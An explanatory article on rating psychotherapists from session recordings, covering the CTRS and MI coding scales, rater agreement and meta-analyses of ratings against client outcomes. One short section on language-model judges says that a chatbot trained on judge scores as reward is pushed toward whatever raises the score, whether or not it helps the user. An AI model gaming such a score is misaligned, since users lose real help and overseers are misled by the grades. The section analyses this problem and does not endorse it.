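# Rating therapists from session recordings, and what it teaches about grading conversations from transcripts

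## What it means to rate therapy from a recording

Psychotherapy researchers often listen to therapists' sessions to judge how well they work. A therapist records an hour with a client, usually as audio. A rater trained on a particular scale plays the recording, scores the therapist on each item and adds up the scores. Researchers, training courses, certifying bodies and some health services then treat the total as a measure of the quality of the therapy.

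The best-known scale of this kind is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, or CTRS. Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, wrote its rating manual in 1980. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) has eleven items, from setting an agenda to assigning homework. The rater marks each from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), for a total out of 66. The rater also ticks a box to show whether they rated the session from a videotape, an audiotape, a transcript or live observation. The transcript option is a little odd, because the top mark for understanding the patient depends partly on the therapist's tone of voice.

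Whichever box applies, the rater can use only the session itself. The form has no space for how the client did afterwards. Two items, on the therapist's strategy and technique, include a printed instruction to disregard whether any change occurred.

Rating therapy sessions takes preparation. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) draws on 1,264 ratings of 413 therapists from the Beck Community Initiative, which trains therapists in a large public mental health system in the United States. The 31 raters were all doctoral-level experts in cognitive therapy. Before rating for the programme, each had to score five recordings in a row to within one point of a reference score on every item, and correctly judge whether the total was at least 40, the usual benchmark for competence. To keep their standards from drifting apart, the raters continued to hold meetings where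 they scored the same recording separately and discussed their differences. But each session in the data had only one rater. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter ideal, in which more than one person rates a random sample of sessions from every phase of the treatment.

### Adherence, competence and outcome

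Cognitive therapy is a fairly short, structured treatment, originally for depression. Therapist and client identify the thoughts that keep the client's distress going and check them against the evidence. The therapist should guide this mostly by asking questions. In one exchange in Young and Beck's manual, a patient who has eaten candy while on a diet concludes that she has no self-control. The therapist gets her to count how often she resisted, which was about a hundred times for the one lapse. Many therapists now practise cognitive therapy as part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a wider family of treatments that also work on behaviour directly.

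Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that helps people voice their own reasons for changing a behaviour such as heavy drinking. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says and avoids arguing for change. MI has its own rating scales.

Adherence is how far a therapist does what the treatment prescribes and avoids what it forbids. Competence is how skilfully and appropriately the therapist does it. A therapist can be adherent without being competent, as another exchange in the Beck Institute manual roughly illustrates. A depressed patient complains of being unable to do anything right in school. The therapist challenges the negative thought with evidence, which is a large part of a cognitive therapist's job. But the therapist constantly contradicts the patient and ends by suggesting that the patient is exaggerating. Young and Beck include the exchange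 as a warning and compare the style to high-pressure selling. A strict rater might also take marks off for adherence, since the treatment favours questions and this therapist mostly argues.

Following a treatment manual and working skilfully overlap in practice, but the extremes are clear. In *A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy*, Muse and McManus (2013) describe a therapist who follows the manual rigidly and without any skill, and another who skilfully delivers techniques from a different treatment.

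Integrity, or fidelity, means adherence and competence together, with evidence that the treatment differs from other treatments. Researchers use the word "integrity" inconsistently. Power and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and found that some researchers combined adherence and competence into one score called integrity, while others gave much the same combination another name.

The outcome is whether the client got better, and none of these terms refers to it. It is a change in the client's symptoms, behaviour or functioning, measured outside the rated conversation. A client sounding relieved at the end of the hour does not count as an outcome, but a symptom questionnaire can measure one. Under a curriculum from Health Education England (2022), trainees in England's public therapy services learn to use a national system that collects symptom and disability measures session by session.

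The alliance is the working relationship between therapist and client, which consists of their bond and their agreement on goals and tasks. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, describe it as a well-recognised contributor to outcome across many kinds of therapy. They also note that competence ratings often include general behaviour, such as building rapport, that belongs to no particular treatment. The CTRS, for example, has an item for collaboration, which Young and Beck define as a form of therapeutic alliance. A high total could therefore reflect a good relationship as well as good cognitive therapy.

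### From checking trials to judging therapists

Researchers were already rating recorded sessions in the 1960s, for qualities such as the therapist's empathy. Ratings of adherence and competence grew out of a problem with trials. Every pill in a drug trial's treatment group contains a known dose, but the treatment in a therapy trial is whatever the therapist says and does in a private room, and two people who both call themselves cognitive therapists may do quite different things. Researchers responded by writing manuals for each therapy, training therapists to follow them, and monitoring the therapists to keep them to the prescribed procedures, as Garfield describes in *The therapist as a neglected variable in psychotherapy research*.

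A large depression trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health followed this plan in the early 1980s, and it took a lot of work. According to *Psychotherapy of Depression*, a grant record listed by Columbia University, one team had three years' funding from July 1980 to train therapists at three sites in just one of the treatments, interpersonal psychotherapy. The team then won a two-year renewal to monitor the quality of the therapists' work with patients and complete a validation study.

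Waltz, Addis and colleagues, in *Testing the Integrity of a Psychotherapy Protocol*, call such ratings manipulation checks, a term from experimental psychology for confirming that an experimenter changed what they set out to change. Trials still run these checks. In the trial behind *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia*, the researchers recorded every session. An independent psychologist used the CTRS to rate one session from the beginning, one from the middle and one from the end of seven randomly chosen courses of each treatment, 42 sessions in all. Under the protocol for *A comparison of emotion-focused therapy and cognitive-behavioural therapy*, experts also test whether the two treatments differ by rating each selected session on the scale for its own therapy and on the scale for the other one.

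A check of this sort works even if the score does not predict outcome. Suppose that all the therapists in a trial score between 40 and 55, and that those at 55 get no better results than those at 40. Readers still know that the clients received cognitive therapy, and can credit or blame it for the results. The score needs to predict outcome only when someone draws a further conclusion from it. For example, dismissing a disappointing trial because its therapists scored too low assumes that higher scorers would have got better results.

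The same scales have since spread to settings that depend much more on this assumption, such as training. Liness, Beale and colleagues (2018), in *The Sustained Effects of CBT Training on Therapist Competence and Patient Outcomes*, used ratings of recorded sessions to assess trainees at the start of a CBT course, at the end, and at least a year later, and also tracked patients' clinical outcomes. The Beck Community Initiative rated its therapists but collected no data on how clients fared, since its purpose was to spread a treatment that already had evidence behind it. Its therapists' average CTRS score rose from about 20 before training to about 39 six months after it, a very large gain.

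That is a reasonable choice if skilful delivery is what makes the treatment work. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge this condition, writing that adherence and competence matter to clinical practice on the assumption that skilful delivery benefits clients. The ratings alone show only that therapists learned to do the things that raters mark highly. Boswell and colleagues think the field has too often stopped there. They say training has traditionally treated adherent and competent delivery as its key result, while research casts doubt on faithful delivery of a protocol as a measure of expertise.

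Ratings matter more to the individual therapist when they are used for certification. The Beck Institute's *Work Sample Guide for Certification* (2022) describes a final step in which the therapist submits a recording of a live session and a written account of the same client's case. The Academy of Cognitive and Behavioral Therapies' *Become a Certified CBT Therapist* describes a similar process and presents the credential as an assurance to clients and employers. Clients and employers presumably take a certificate to mean that its holder is good at helping people, though it could mean only that the holder practises cognitive therapy, which is the same modest claim that a trial check supports.

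Applicants also know what the raters will look for. CACBT, the Canadian certifying association, advises them in its *Certification FAQs* to study the rating scale and score two or three of their own sessions before submitting one. This is sensible advice, but it means the recording may not be typical of the therapist's work. Muse and McManus note that therapists in general often choose which sessions to submit for rating, and may choose their best ones or sessions with especially suitable patients. They also call the usual CTRS pass mark "somewhat arbitrary". It sits one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) below the average of an early group of CBT therapists. It therefore marks where a therapist stands among other therapists, and nobody had derived it by finding the score below which clients start to do worse.

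Health services use ratings to audit the quality of the care they provide. Power and colleagues favour routine monitoring, and report that some services require therapists to demonstrate adherence and competence as part of their practice and supervision. They also observe that the emphasis on these qualities in trials, training and services rests on the assumption that outcomes depend on them.

Judging therapists by their clients' outcomes instead of recordings can be misleading. As Muse and McManus explain, outcomes also depend on how ill the clients were, how long they had been ill and what else was going on in their lives, so a therapist who takes the hardest cases can look incompetent. One therapist also treats too few people for these differences to even out quickly. A rating is at least based on something the therapist did. Researchers have mostly used correlations to study whether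 ratings can stand in for outcomes.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. Suppose a researcher has, for each of 200 clients, a rating of one session and the client's improvement on a depression questionnaire by the end of treatment. The researcher plots each client as a point, with the rating along the bottom and the improvement up the side. The value of *r* is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they all lie on a descending one, and 0 if they show no upward or downward trend.

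Most correlations in this field are positive and small. Power and colleagues, for instance, found an *r* of 0.17 between competence and outcome in one pool of 27 studies. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which here is about 3%. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of every 100 clients whose sessions scored in the top half for competence, about 55 will also be in the top half for improvement, compared with 50 by chance.

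A difference of that size could matter to a service that treats a hundred thousand people a year, but it is not much help in judging from one recording whether a therapist is any good. The cause is also unclear. Skilful therapy may help clients improve, but clients who are already improving may also be easier to treat skilfully, and the correlation is consistent with both.

### When the rater is a language model

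A model judge is a language model that reads a transcript and scores it against a written rubric. Developers can use one to grade how much a chatbot's conversations helped the user, but the transcript doesn't show what happened to the user afterward, so the judge has the same limit as a human rater. The score can also serve as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. This adds a pressure to score well that a trial check lacks. A therapist recording a session for certification has some reason to tailor it to the rating scale, for an hour or so. A chatbot in training may be scored many thousands of times, and each round strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, whether or not it helped the user.

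## How the rating scales work and how far raters agree

### The cognitive therapy scales

The CTRS groups six of its eleven items as general therapeutic skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding the patient, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, and pacing. The other five cover the cognitive therapy itself: guided discovery, focusing on key thoughts or behaviours, the strategy for change, the application of techniques, and homework.

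The Beck Institute form has a short description beside each even-numbered score, so the rater mostly chooses between 0, 2, 4 and 6. An odd number means the session fell between two descriptions. For example, a therapist who sets a very good agenda but establishes no priorities gets a 5. When none of the descriptions fits, the rater can use a general scale from 0 (poor) through 3 (satisfactory) to 6 (excellent).

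Guided discovery means leading patients to their own conclusions, mostly by asking questions, and rating it takes a lot of judgement. The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980) compares the good cognitive therapist to a skilled teacher, not a lawyer. A therapist who lectures or cross-examines gets a 0. One who relies too heavily on persuasion, but is supportive enough that the patient doesn't seem to feel attacked, gets a 2. For a 4, the therapist must mostly help the patient towards new perspectives by examining evidence or considering alternatives. A therapist who is "especially adept" at this gets a 6. The rater has to decide when a helpful question becomes an argument, and how skilled a therapist must be to count as "especially adept".

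Two other items separate choosing a technique from carrying it out. A therapist who picks the right technique but uses it poorly should score high on strategy and low on application.

British services and trials often use a later revision, the CTS-R. It splits the item on key thoughts and behaviours in two and adds one on drawing out the patient's emotions, among other changes, for a total of twelve items. Each is still scored from 0 to 6. According to the form, *CTS R* (2022), a 0 means the therapist did not do that part of the therapy, and a 6 means the therapist did it with very high skill. One number therefore covers both adherence and competence. The usual pass mark is half the maximum, or 36 out of 72. *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* describes the national standard as this mark plus a score of at least 2 on every item.

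*Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022) describes the CTRS-R, a newer Beck Institute form that relies largely on yes-or-no questions. For the agenda item, the rater checks whether the therapist did five things: made a link to the previous session, identified significant events since then, reviewed the homework, checked the client's mood, and identified goals for the session. A therapist who did none of these gets a 0, one who did some gets a 1, and one who did all five gets a 2. A 3 requires some further refinements. A therapist who missed only the mood check therefore gets the same score as one who did only the mood check. Pacing is also scored by exact times, so a 57-minute session can get a 2 but not a 3.

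| Scale | Items | Marks per item | Maximum | Usual pass mark | Pass mark as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRS | 11 | 0–6 | 66 | 40 | 61% |
| CTS-R | 12 | 0–6 | 72 | 36, with at least 2 on every item | 50% |
| CTRS-R | 11 | 0–3 | 33 | 22 | 67% |

With these pass marks, whether a therapist counts as competent depends partly on which form the rater uses. A therapist who scores 3 on every item of the CTS-R gets exactly 36 and passes. The same marks on the CTRS total 33, a clear fail, even though 3 means "satisfactory" on that form's general scale.

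### Counting what the counsellor says

Raters of motivational interviewing (MI) also make overall judgements, but much of their work is counting. The older of the two main systems is the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC). William Miller, a founder of MI and not the Miller behind the CTRS-R, used it with Yahne and other colleagues in a 2004 trial of training methods. *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* describes a procedure in which a coder goes through the recording three times.

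On the first pass, the coder listens to the first twenty minutes of the interview without stopping, then gives global ratings to the counsellor, the client and their interaction. One of these ratings is for "MI spirit", roughly how far the counsellor works as the client's partner and leaves the decisions to the client. The global ratings come first so that the counts from the second pass don't influence them. On the second pass, the coder assigns each thing either person says to one of a fixed set of categories. On the third, the coder presses timer switches to record how long each person talks.

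An open question invites the client to talk at some length, while a closed one needs only a word or two in reply. A reflection gives back what the client has said. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases it, and a complex one adds a meaning or feeling that the client only implied. Some counsellor statements, such as those that confront the client or give advice without permission, are inconsistent with MI. The coder also looks for change talk and its opposite in what the client says.

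Miller and colleagues calculated six summary figures for each recording rather than a single total: the rating for MI spirit, the percentage of responses consistent with MI, the ratio of reflections to questions, the percentage of open questions, the percentage of complex reflections, and the counsellor's share of the talking time. The reflection-to-question ratio is probably the easiest to interpret. Before the first workshops, the counsellors due to attend averaged 0.58 reflections per question, or about four reflections for every seven questions.

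The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, is a shorter code derived from the MISC that covers only the counsellor. Coders give a few global ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5 in recent versions, and count what the counsellor says. They then calculate many of the same ratios and percentages as in the MISC. Trainers commonly treat one reflection per question as fair practice and two as good.

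### One exchange and two raters

In this invented exchange, the therapist begins by asking a client who has been drinking in the evenings, "How did you get on with the drinks diary?" She says she filled it in, and that Thursday was bad. She drank a whole bottle of wine and slept through her daughter's school play. "I'm a useless mother," she says. The therapist says, "You missed her play, and you're ashamed of it." The client replies that her daughter didn't even complain, and that she can't keep doing this. The therapist says, "It would have been easier if she'd shouted at you," and the client agrees. The therapist asks, "What else did you do with her this week?" The client says she took her daughter swimming and helped with her maths most nights. The therapist asks, "Would a useless mother do that?" The client says, "I suppose not, but wine is the only thing that gets me through the evening."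 The therapist replies, "This week, whenever you want a drink, write down what was going through your mind just before."

Real raters would hear much more before scoring, but suppose a lenient rater and a strict one had to score this exchange on its own.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| CTRS: understanding | 5 | 3 |
| CTRS: guided discovery | 4 | 2 |
| CTRS: homework | 4 | 4 |
| MI: reflections | 2 | 2 |
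| MI: questions | 3 | 2 |
| MI: reflection-to-question ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| MI: complex reflections | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The raters agree about homework. The therapist reviewed the last assignment and set a standard new one relevant to the problem. This is close to the form's description of a 4.

The lenient rater gives a higher score for understanding because the therapist saw why the daughter's silence hurt. The strict rater gives a lower score because the therapist went straight on to the homework after the client said something bleak about her evenings. Both things happened, and the form has no rule for weighing one against the other.

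They also disagree about "Would a useless mother do that?" The lenient rater thinks the therapist has helped the client find evidence against a harsh belief and let her draw the conclusion. The strict rater thinks the question has only one acceptable answer, so it is persuasion phrased as a question. Experienced cognitive therapists could probably defend either view.

The lenient rater's three marks average 4.3 and the strict rater's average 3. Over all eleven items, those averages would give totals of about 48 and 33, so only the lenient rater's total would reach the pass mark of 40.

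Under the MI codes, the strict rater records the "useless mother" question as a confrontation rather than a question, which oddly improves the therapist's reflection-to-question ratio. The raters also differ over whether the reflection "you're ashamed of it" is complex. The lenient rater says it is, because the client never mentioned shame, but the strict rater thinks "useless mother" already implied shame. Both mark the therapist's last sentence as inconsistent with MI because the therapist gives an instruction without asking permission, although the same sentence earned most of the credit for homework on the CTRS.

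### How far raters agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares how much scores vary between sessions with how much they vary because raters disagree:

ICC = variance between sessions ÷ (variance between sessions + variance from disagreement)

Suppose that sessions differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and disagreement between raters adds a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the ICC is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. If the same raters then score a group of similarly trained therapists, whose sessions differ with a standard deviation of only 5, the ICC falls to 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5, even though the raters disagree no more than before.

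This matters for the most quoted figure about the CTRS, a moderate ICC of 0.59. Goldberg and colleagues report it from a 1986 test of the scale by Vallis and colleagues. The therapists were a small group of psychologists and doctors in a research training programme, so their sessions may have been fairly alike. The test was also the smallest in Kühne, Meister and colleagues' 2019 review of the evidence on agreement, *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?*, with only ten rated recordings.

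Later results from the Beck Community Initiative look much better. *The Factor Structure of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (Affrunti and Creed, 2019) reports an ICC of 0.89 for the total score, based on 45 sessions that more than one rater had scored. The clinicians worked in community clinics, and their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. With that spread, an ICC of 0.89 implies a typical error of about 3 points in a therapist's total, while an ICC of 0.59 would imply about 6, enough to pass or fail many therapists wrongly.

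Kühne and colleagues combined one ICC from each of 20 studies, covering 1,272 recordings and several kinds of therapy. The pooled ICC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.87), which is good by the usual standards. But this average is hard to use because the ICCs varied so widely, from 0.42 to 0.97. The reviewers attributed about 90% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether the number of raters, the use of audio or video, the type of therapy and several other features explained these differences. None had a statistically significant effect, though rater training and the choice of scale came closest. With only 20 studies, the reviewers could easily have missed an important effect.

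The 0.82 may also overstate the reliability of a single rater's scores, because several of the pooled coefficients describe the average of two raters' scores. An average is steadier because individual quirks partly cancel out. If 0.82 were the figure for a pair of raters, a standard formula would put the figure for one rater at about 0.69. The lower figure is more relevant to training programmes and certifying bodies that use a single rater.

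*The quality of research exploring in session measures of CBT competence* (2021) cites an earlier review which found that studies using the CTRS or CTS-R seldom reported agreement between raters, and that the level of agreement varied among those that did.

Raters who give a session different scores can still agree on whether it passes. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications to an evidence-based psychotherapy*, training consultants all rated the same 15 sessions with the CTRS. Their ICC was 0.61, but they agreed on whether the total reached the pass mark of 40 for 14 of the sessions (93%). This is less impressive if most of the sessions were far from the pass mark, where a difference of a few points wouldn't change the result.

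High agreement also doesn't show that the scores are correct. An ICC of 0.89 is good evidence that the Beck Community Initiative taught its raters a shared standard, but another programme could train its raters equally well in a somewhat different one.

### Counts and judgements

Raters agree much more on some parts of a scale than on others. Miller and colleagues had a second coder score 50 recordings that their busiest coder had already scored. The ICC was 0.95 for the reflection-to-question ratio, 0.86 for the percentage of open questions, 0.71 for the percentage of responses consistent with MI, 0.65 for MI spirit, and only 0.51 for the percentage of reflections that were complex. They didn't recalculate the figure for talking time, which had consistently been at least 0.97.

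It is easier to tell whether something is a question than whether a reflection added meaning. Counting errors also tend to have little effect over a long recording. If a counsellor makes 30 reflections and asks 40 questions, moving one question into another category changes the ratio from 0.75 to 0.77. But a coder with a stricter definition of a complex reflection will apply it to all 30, so the disagreement builds up.

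The CTRS shows a similar but less consistent pattern. In Affrunti and Creed's data, homework had the highest ICC, at 0.94, and interpersonal effectiveness the lowest, at 0.75. Understanding and guided discovery were both at 0.77. Young and Beck had warned in their manual that understanding and interpersonal effectiveness were hard to agree on. But raters also agreed closely on the strategy for change (0.89) and the application of techniques (0.88), which surely take judgement. These raters were experts with an extra set of scoring rules, which may have made scoring these items more like filling in a checklist.

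Two licensed clinicians agreed much less when they used the CTRS to score conversations between chatbots and simulated patients for *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework, but 0.35 for the application of techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery. The conversations had only ten turns, five from each side, so the clinicians had little material to judge.

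Scales should include qualities that raters can't count, even though raters agree less about them. Talking time is about as reliable as a measure can be, but Miller and colleagues found that it was less closely related to their other measures of MI skill than any of those were to one another. A counsellor can talk for the right share of the session and still say unhelpful things. Designers included the harder items because they thought those qualities mattered, and dropping them would improve agreement only by leaving those qualities unmeasured.

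### Whether the items measure separate skills

Young and Beck described identifying a therapist's specific strengths and weaknesses as one of the most important functions of the eleven-item scale. They also named the main obstacle to this, a halo effect. Raters who think a therapist is good tend to give high marks on every item, and raters who think a session is bad tend to give low marks on every item.

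Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. In 90 recordings of nine therapists, Vallis and colleagues found that eight CTRS items formed one group, which accounted for 65% of the variation in scores. Agenda, pacing and homework formed a second, much smaller group. These groups did not match the form's division into general skills and cognitive therapy skills, since the first included items from both halves.

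Affrunti and Creed had far more data, 1,298 sessions from 355 clinicians, and could not reproduce that result. In sessions with adults, they found one group of items about the relationship and another about cognitive therapy and the structure of the session. In sessions with children, all eleven items formed a single group.

Goldberg and colleagues analysed a similar body of ratings from the same programme and separated two questions that earlier studies had combined. The first was how the items vary across a single therapist's sessions. The items fell into three groups: the structure of the session (agenda, feedback, pacing and homework), techniques specific to CBT, and relationship skills. A therapist can run a tightly structured session with one client and a warm but loosely structured one with the next, and raters notice the difference. This is some evidence against an overwhelming halo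 effect, which would have made all the items rise and fall together.

When Goldberg and colleagues compared therapists' average marks, they found only one group of items. Therapists who averaged high marks on some items tended to do so on the rest. The researchers conclude that the CTRS is most useful for broad distinctions between therapists, while the three groups of items can add detail about particular sessions.

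The single group may mean that being a good cognitive therapist is largely one skill. It could also arise from training, without any general talent. The recordings came from every stage of training, and the programme raised scores a great deal, so a therapist whose rated sessions happened to come mostly from after the training would probably have higher averages in every area.

Adherence and competence are also hard to rate separately in practice. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence and Competence Scale (CTACS)* examines an instrument that scores each one, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.97. Raters seldom scored a session high on one and low on the other, though the distinction may still be a good one in theory.

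If most items give much the same information, a shorter scale should work nearly as well. Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, had experienced therapists rate fifteen-minute samples of 50 sessions on four items. Agreement with the scores experts had given those sessions on the full CTS-R was between 0.71 and 0.88, about as high as two raters usually reach when both use a full scale.

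### What else moves a score

Young and Beck noticed that raters attach their own meanings to the numbers. The harshest raters gave a 1 to any therapist they found unsatisfactory, while the most generous gave a 5 to one who had merely "tried hard". The scale's written descriptions are meant to prevent this, but raters can also differ over what they heard. Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, asked experts about specific things that six therapists had done in a session. Experts who disagreed with the consensus about these behaviours also gave competence scores further from everyone else's.

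Raters' experience seems to affect agreement in some studies and not in others. Kühne and colleagues describe one in which two experts rated CBT sessions with an ICC of 0.90 and two undergraduates with an ICC of 0.80, but agreement between the experts and the undergraduates was only 0.68. The two pairs were apparently looking for somewhat different things. In another study, of a simpler educational treatment for depression, experts agreed with novices about as well as they agreed with one another.

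The choice of recording also affects the score. Miller and colleagues asked counsellors to send in a session that showed their best performance. This suited a study of what training makes possible, but such sessions are weaker evidence of how counsellors usually work. Clinicians in the Beck Community Initiative also chose their own sessions. Agreement between raters can depend on which part of a session they score. In one small study that Kühne and colleagues include, raters had an ICC of 0.84 for the first of three twenty-minute segments and 0.60 for the third.

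The client's influence is harder to account for, because a therapist can only be as collaborative as the client allows. A client who has done the homework gives the therapist something to review, while one who arrives in a crisis may disrupt the agenda from the start. CTRS raters must therefore consider how difficult the patient seems to be, and the CTS-R form includes guidance on adjusting scores for patients who are less suited to cognitive therapy. For one CTRS-R question, raters judge whether the therapist's technique would be likely to help "a motivated client", whether or not the actual client is motivated. All of these adjustments require the rater to imagine how the session would have gone with a different client.

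They don't seem to remove the problem. Imel, Baer and colleagues (2011) studied ratings of therapists who were giving a brief treatment for substance use built on MI. The client's motivation at the start of the session consistently predicted how adherent and competent the therapist was rated. So did the number of days the client used drugs or alcohol during treatment. Causation could run either way in the second result, since better therapy might reduce substance use. The first result is harder to credit to the therapist's work in that session, because the session had barely started, although earlier sessions may have raised the client's motivation. Imel and colleagues conclude that trial analyses should account for therapist and client influencing each other.

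Differences between clients help to explain why one therapist's scores vary so much. Goldberg and colleagues found that differences between therapists accounted for between 8% of the variation in scores on a CTRS item (strategy for change) and 21% (interpersonal effectiveness). The rest, about four-fifths or more, was variation between sessions by the same therapist. Affrunti and Creed found that differences between clinicians accounted for about 2% of the variation in their sample.

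Some of the variation within therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' data is improvement, because many of them had sessions from both before and after training. Some is disagreement between raters, since different people could score different sessions. The data didn't identify clients, so nobody could tell how much of the rest came from differences between them. These figures therefore don't show that therapists are nearly interchangeable, but a single CTRS score in this programme was a poor guide to the same therapist's next score.

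### How many sessions a stable score needs

Two coders can agree almost perfectly about a recording that is unrepresentative of the counsellor. In Miller and colleagues' trial, each counsellor interviewed an actor playing a client just after the workshop, and about three-quarters also sent in a session with a real client four months later. The correlation between counsellors' reflection-to-question ratios in the two sessions was 0.26, although two coders had an ICC of 0.95 on the same measure. For the other five measures, the correlations between sessions ranged from 0.14 to 0.24. These correlations are very low, though they probably understate how consistent counsellors are, because some counsellors had received coaching or feedback between the sessions and only the second session was with a real client.

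Averaging over more sessions helps, because good and bad days partly cancel out. If a share *p* of the variation in single-session scores lies between therapists, the reliability of a therapist's average over *k* sessions is:

reliability = *kp* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

If *p* is 0.15, near the middle of the range that Goldberg and colleagues found for individual items, the reliability is 0.15 for one session, 0.35 for three (about the average number per therapist in their data), and 0.68 for twelve. The calculation is rough because it treats the sessions as independent samples of a therapist's work and uses figures for individual items in place of one for the whole scale.

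A direct estimate gives about the same number. Dennhag and colleagues used recordings from a large trial of treatments for cocaine dependence. According to Kühne and colleagues, they found that an adequately reliable competence score for a cognitive therapist requires rating four sessions with each of three patients, or twelve sessions in all. Most studies in the review rated far fewer, most commonly one session per patient. Kühne and colleagues suggest that cost is a major reason, since trained raters are expensive and the sessions are long.

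The epilepsy clinic trial covered its therapists unevenly despite a serious effort. Its researchers randomly sampled 251 of the 2,269 available sessions, so therapists could not choose their best work. The average was about 12 sessions per therapist, but some therapists had 60 and others had one. A random sample of this size gives a fair picture of the therapy across the whole trial, but very little information about therapists with only one rated session. Scores based on so few sessions are unstable, which will also weaken any correlation between therapists' competence and their clients' outcomes.

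## What the meta-analyses found about ratings and client outcomes

Researchers have compared therapists' scores with their clients' improvement since the early 1980s, but most of the studies were too small to show reliably whether the two are related. Studies in the largest collection average about 90 clients, while a researcher needs about 270 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17. Meta-analyses address this by combining the results of many studies into one average, with more weight on the larger ones. In the four main meta-analyses, the average correlation between therapists' rated competence and client outcomes ranges from 0.03 to 0.24.

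### Two early reviews

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) reviewed 36 studies, including unpublished dissertations. Most of the studies were of individual therapy with adults. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Neither differed significantly from zero.

The average correlation between competence and outcome came from only 17 studies, and the correlation varied with the clinical problem being treated. According to *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, it was 0.28 in the five studies that treated depression. Three of those were of CBT, one of interpersonal psychotherapy, and one of psychodynamic therapy, which explores unconscious conflicts and past relationships. One possible reason for the difference, which Branson, Shafran and Myles (2015) cite from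 the review in *Investigating the relationship between competence and patient outcome with CBT*, is that Young and Beck designed their scale for the treatment of depression, and nobody had established that it measures competence with other problems.

Webb and colleagues also found a significantly smaller correlation between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance. Part of what raters credited as competence may therefore have been a good working relationship.

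*The Relationship between Therapist's Competence and Adherence to Outcome in Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy* (Zarafonitis-Mueller, Kuhr and Bechdolf, 2014) covers 13 studies, all of CBT. Seven measured competence and seven measured adherence, with one study measuring both. Competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 on average, and at 0.38 for clients with major depression. Adherence again had no significant link with outcome. The reviewers concluded that skilful CBT contributes to improvement, but merely following the manual does not seem to.

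The two reviews disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Webb and colleagues' depression studies were mostly of CBT, and their figure of 0.28 is not far from the second review's 0.38. But the second review is weak independent confirmation of the first, because it probably reused some of the same depression studies and because one unusually strong result can greatly change an average of seven.

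### Children and adolescents

*Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies of clients aged up to 21, all published in peer-reviewed journals. About half of the studies were of treatments for behaviour problems, including offending, and the most common treatment was family therapy. Outside observers rated adherence in 13 of the 29 studies that measured it. In the rest, supervisors, clients or the therapists themselves rated it.

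The average correlation between adherence and outcome was 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.134). This is statistically significant, but it corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. The average correlation with outcome was 0.026 for competence (nine samples) and 0.06 for combined adherence and competence scores (five samples), and neither was significant.

In 24 of the 29 adherence studies, the researchers reported a significant link with at least one outcome. Many of them tested several outcomes or several parts of adherence, and a researcher who runs enough tests will usually find a significant link. This makes the count sound much more impressive than a correlation of 0.096. Collyer and colleagues averaged the results within each study, which removes most of the advantage of running many tests.

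They also tested whether unpublished studies could have skewed their averages. A standard test found no sign of missing studies, though with so few studies it could easily have failed to detect any. They then recalculated the averages assuming researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Moderate bias would lower the adherence correlation to about 0.07, and severe bias would reverse it to about −0.19. Nobody knows whether the bias was that severe, but it wouldn't take much bias to produce a correlation this small.

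For children, adherence had a slight link with outcome and competence had none, while the adult reviews suggest the opposite. This contrast doesn't support strong conclusions, because Collyer and colleagues entered a result as zero when a paper reported only that it was not significant. That rule is cautious, but it lowers an average based on nine samples.

### The largest review

Power and colleagues set stricter criteria. They included only studies of adults in face-to-face therapy in which trained raters scored recordings or transcripts and researchers measured outcomes with a validated instrument after therapy ended. They excluded ratings of role-plays and scores given by therapists or clients.

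The search, run in August 2020, found about 7,100 records, and 62 studies qualified. These gave 91 correlations: 45 for adherence, 39 for competence and 7 for integrity. Depression was the most common problem and CBT the most common treatment. On average, raters had scored about a third of each client's sessions.

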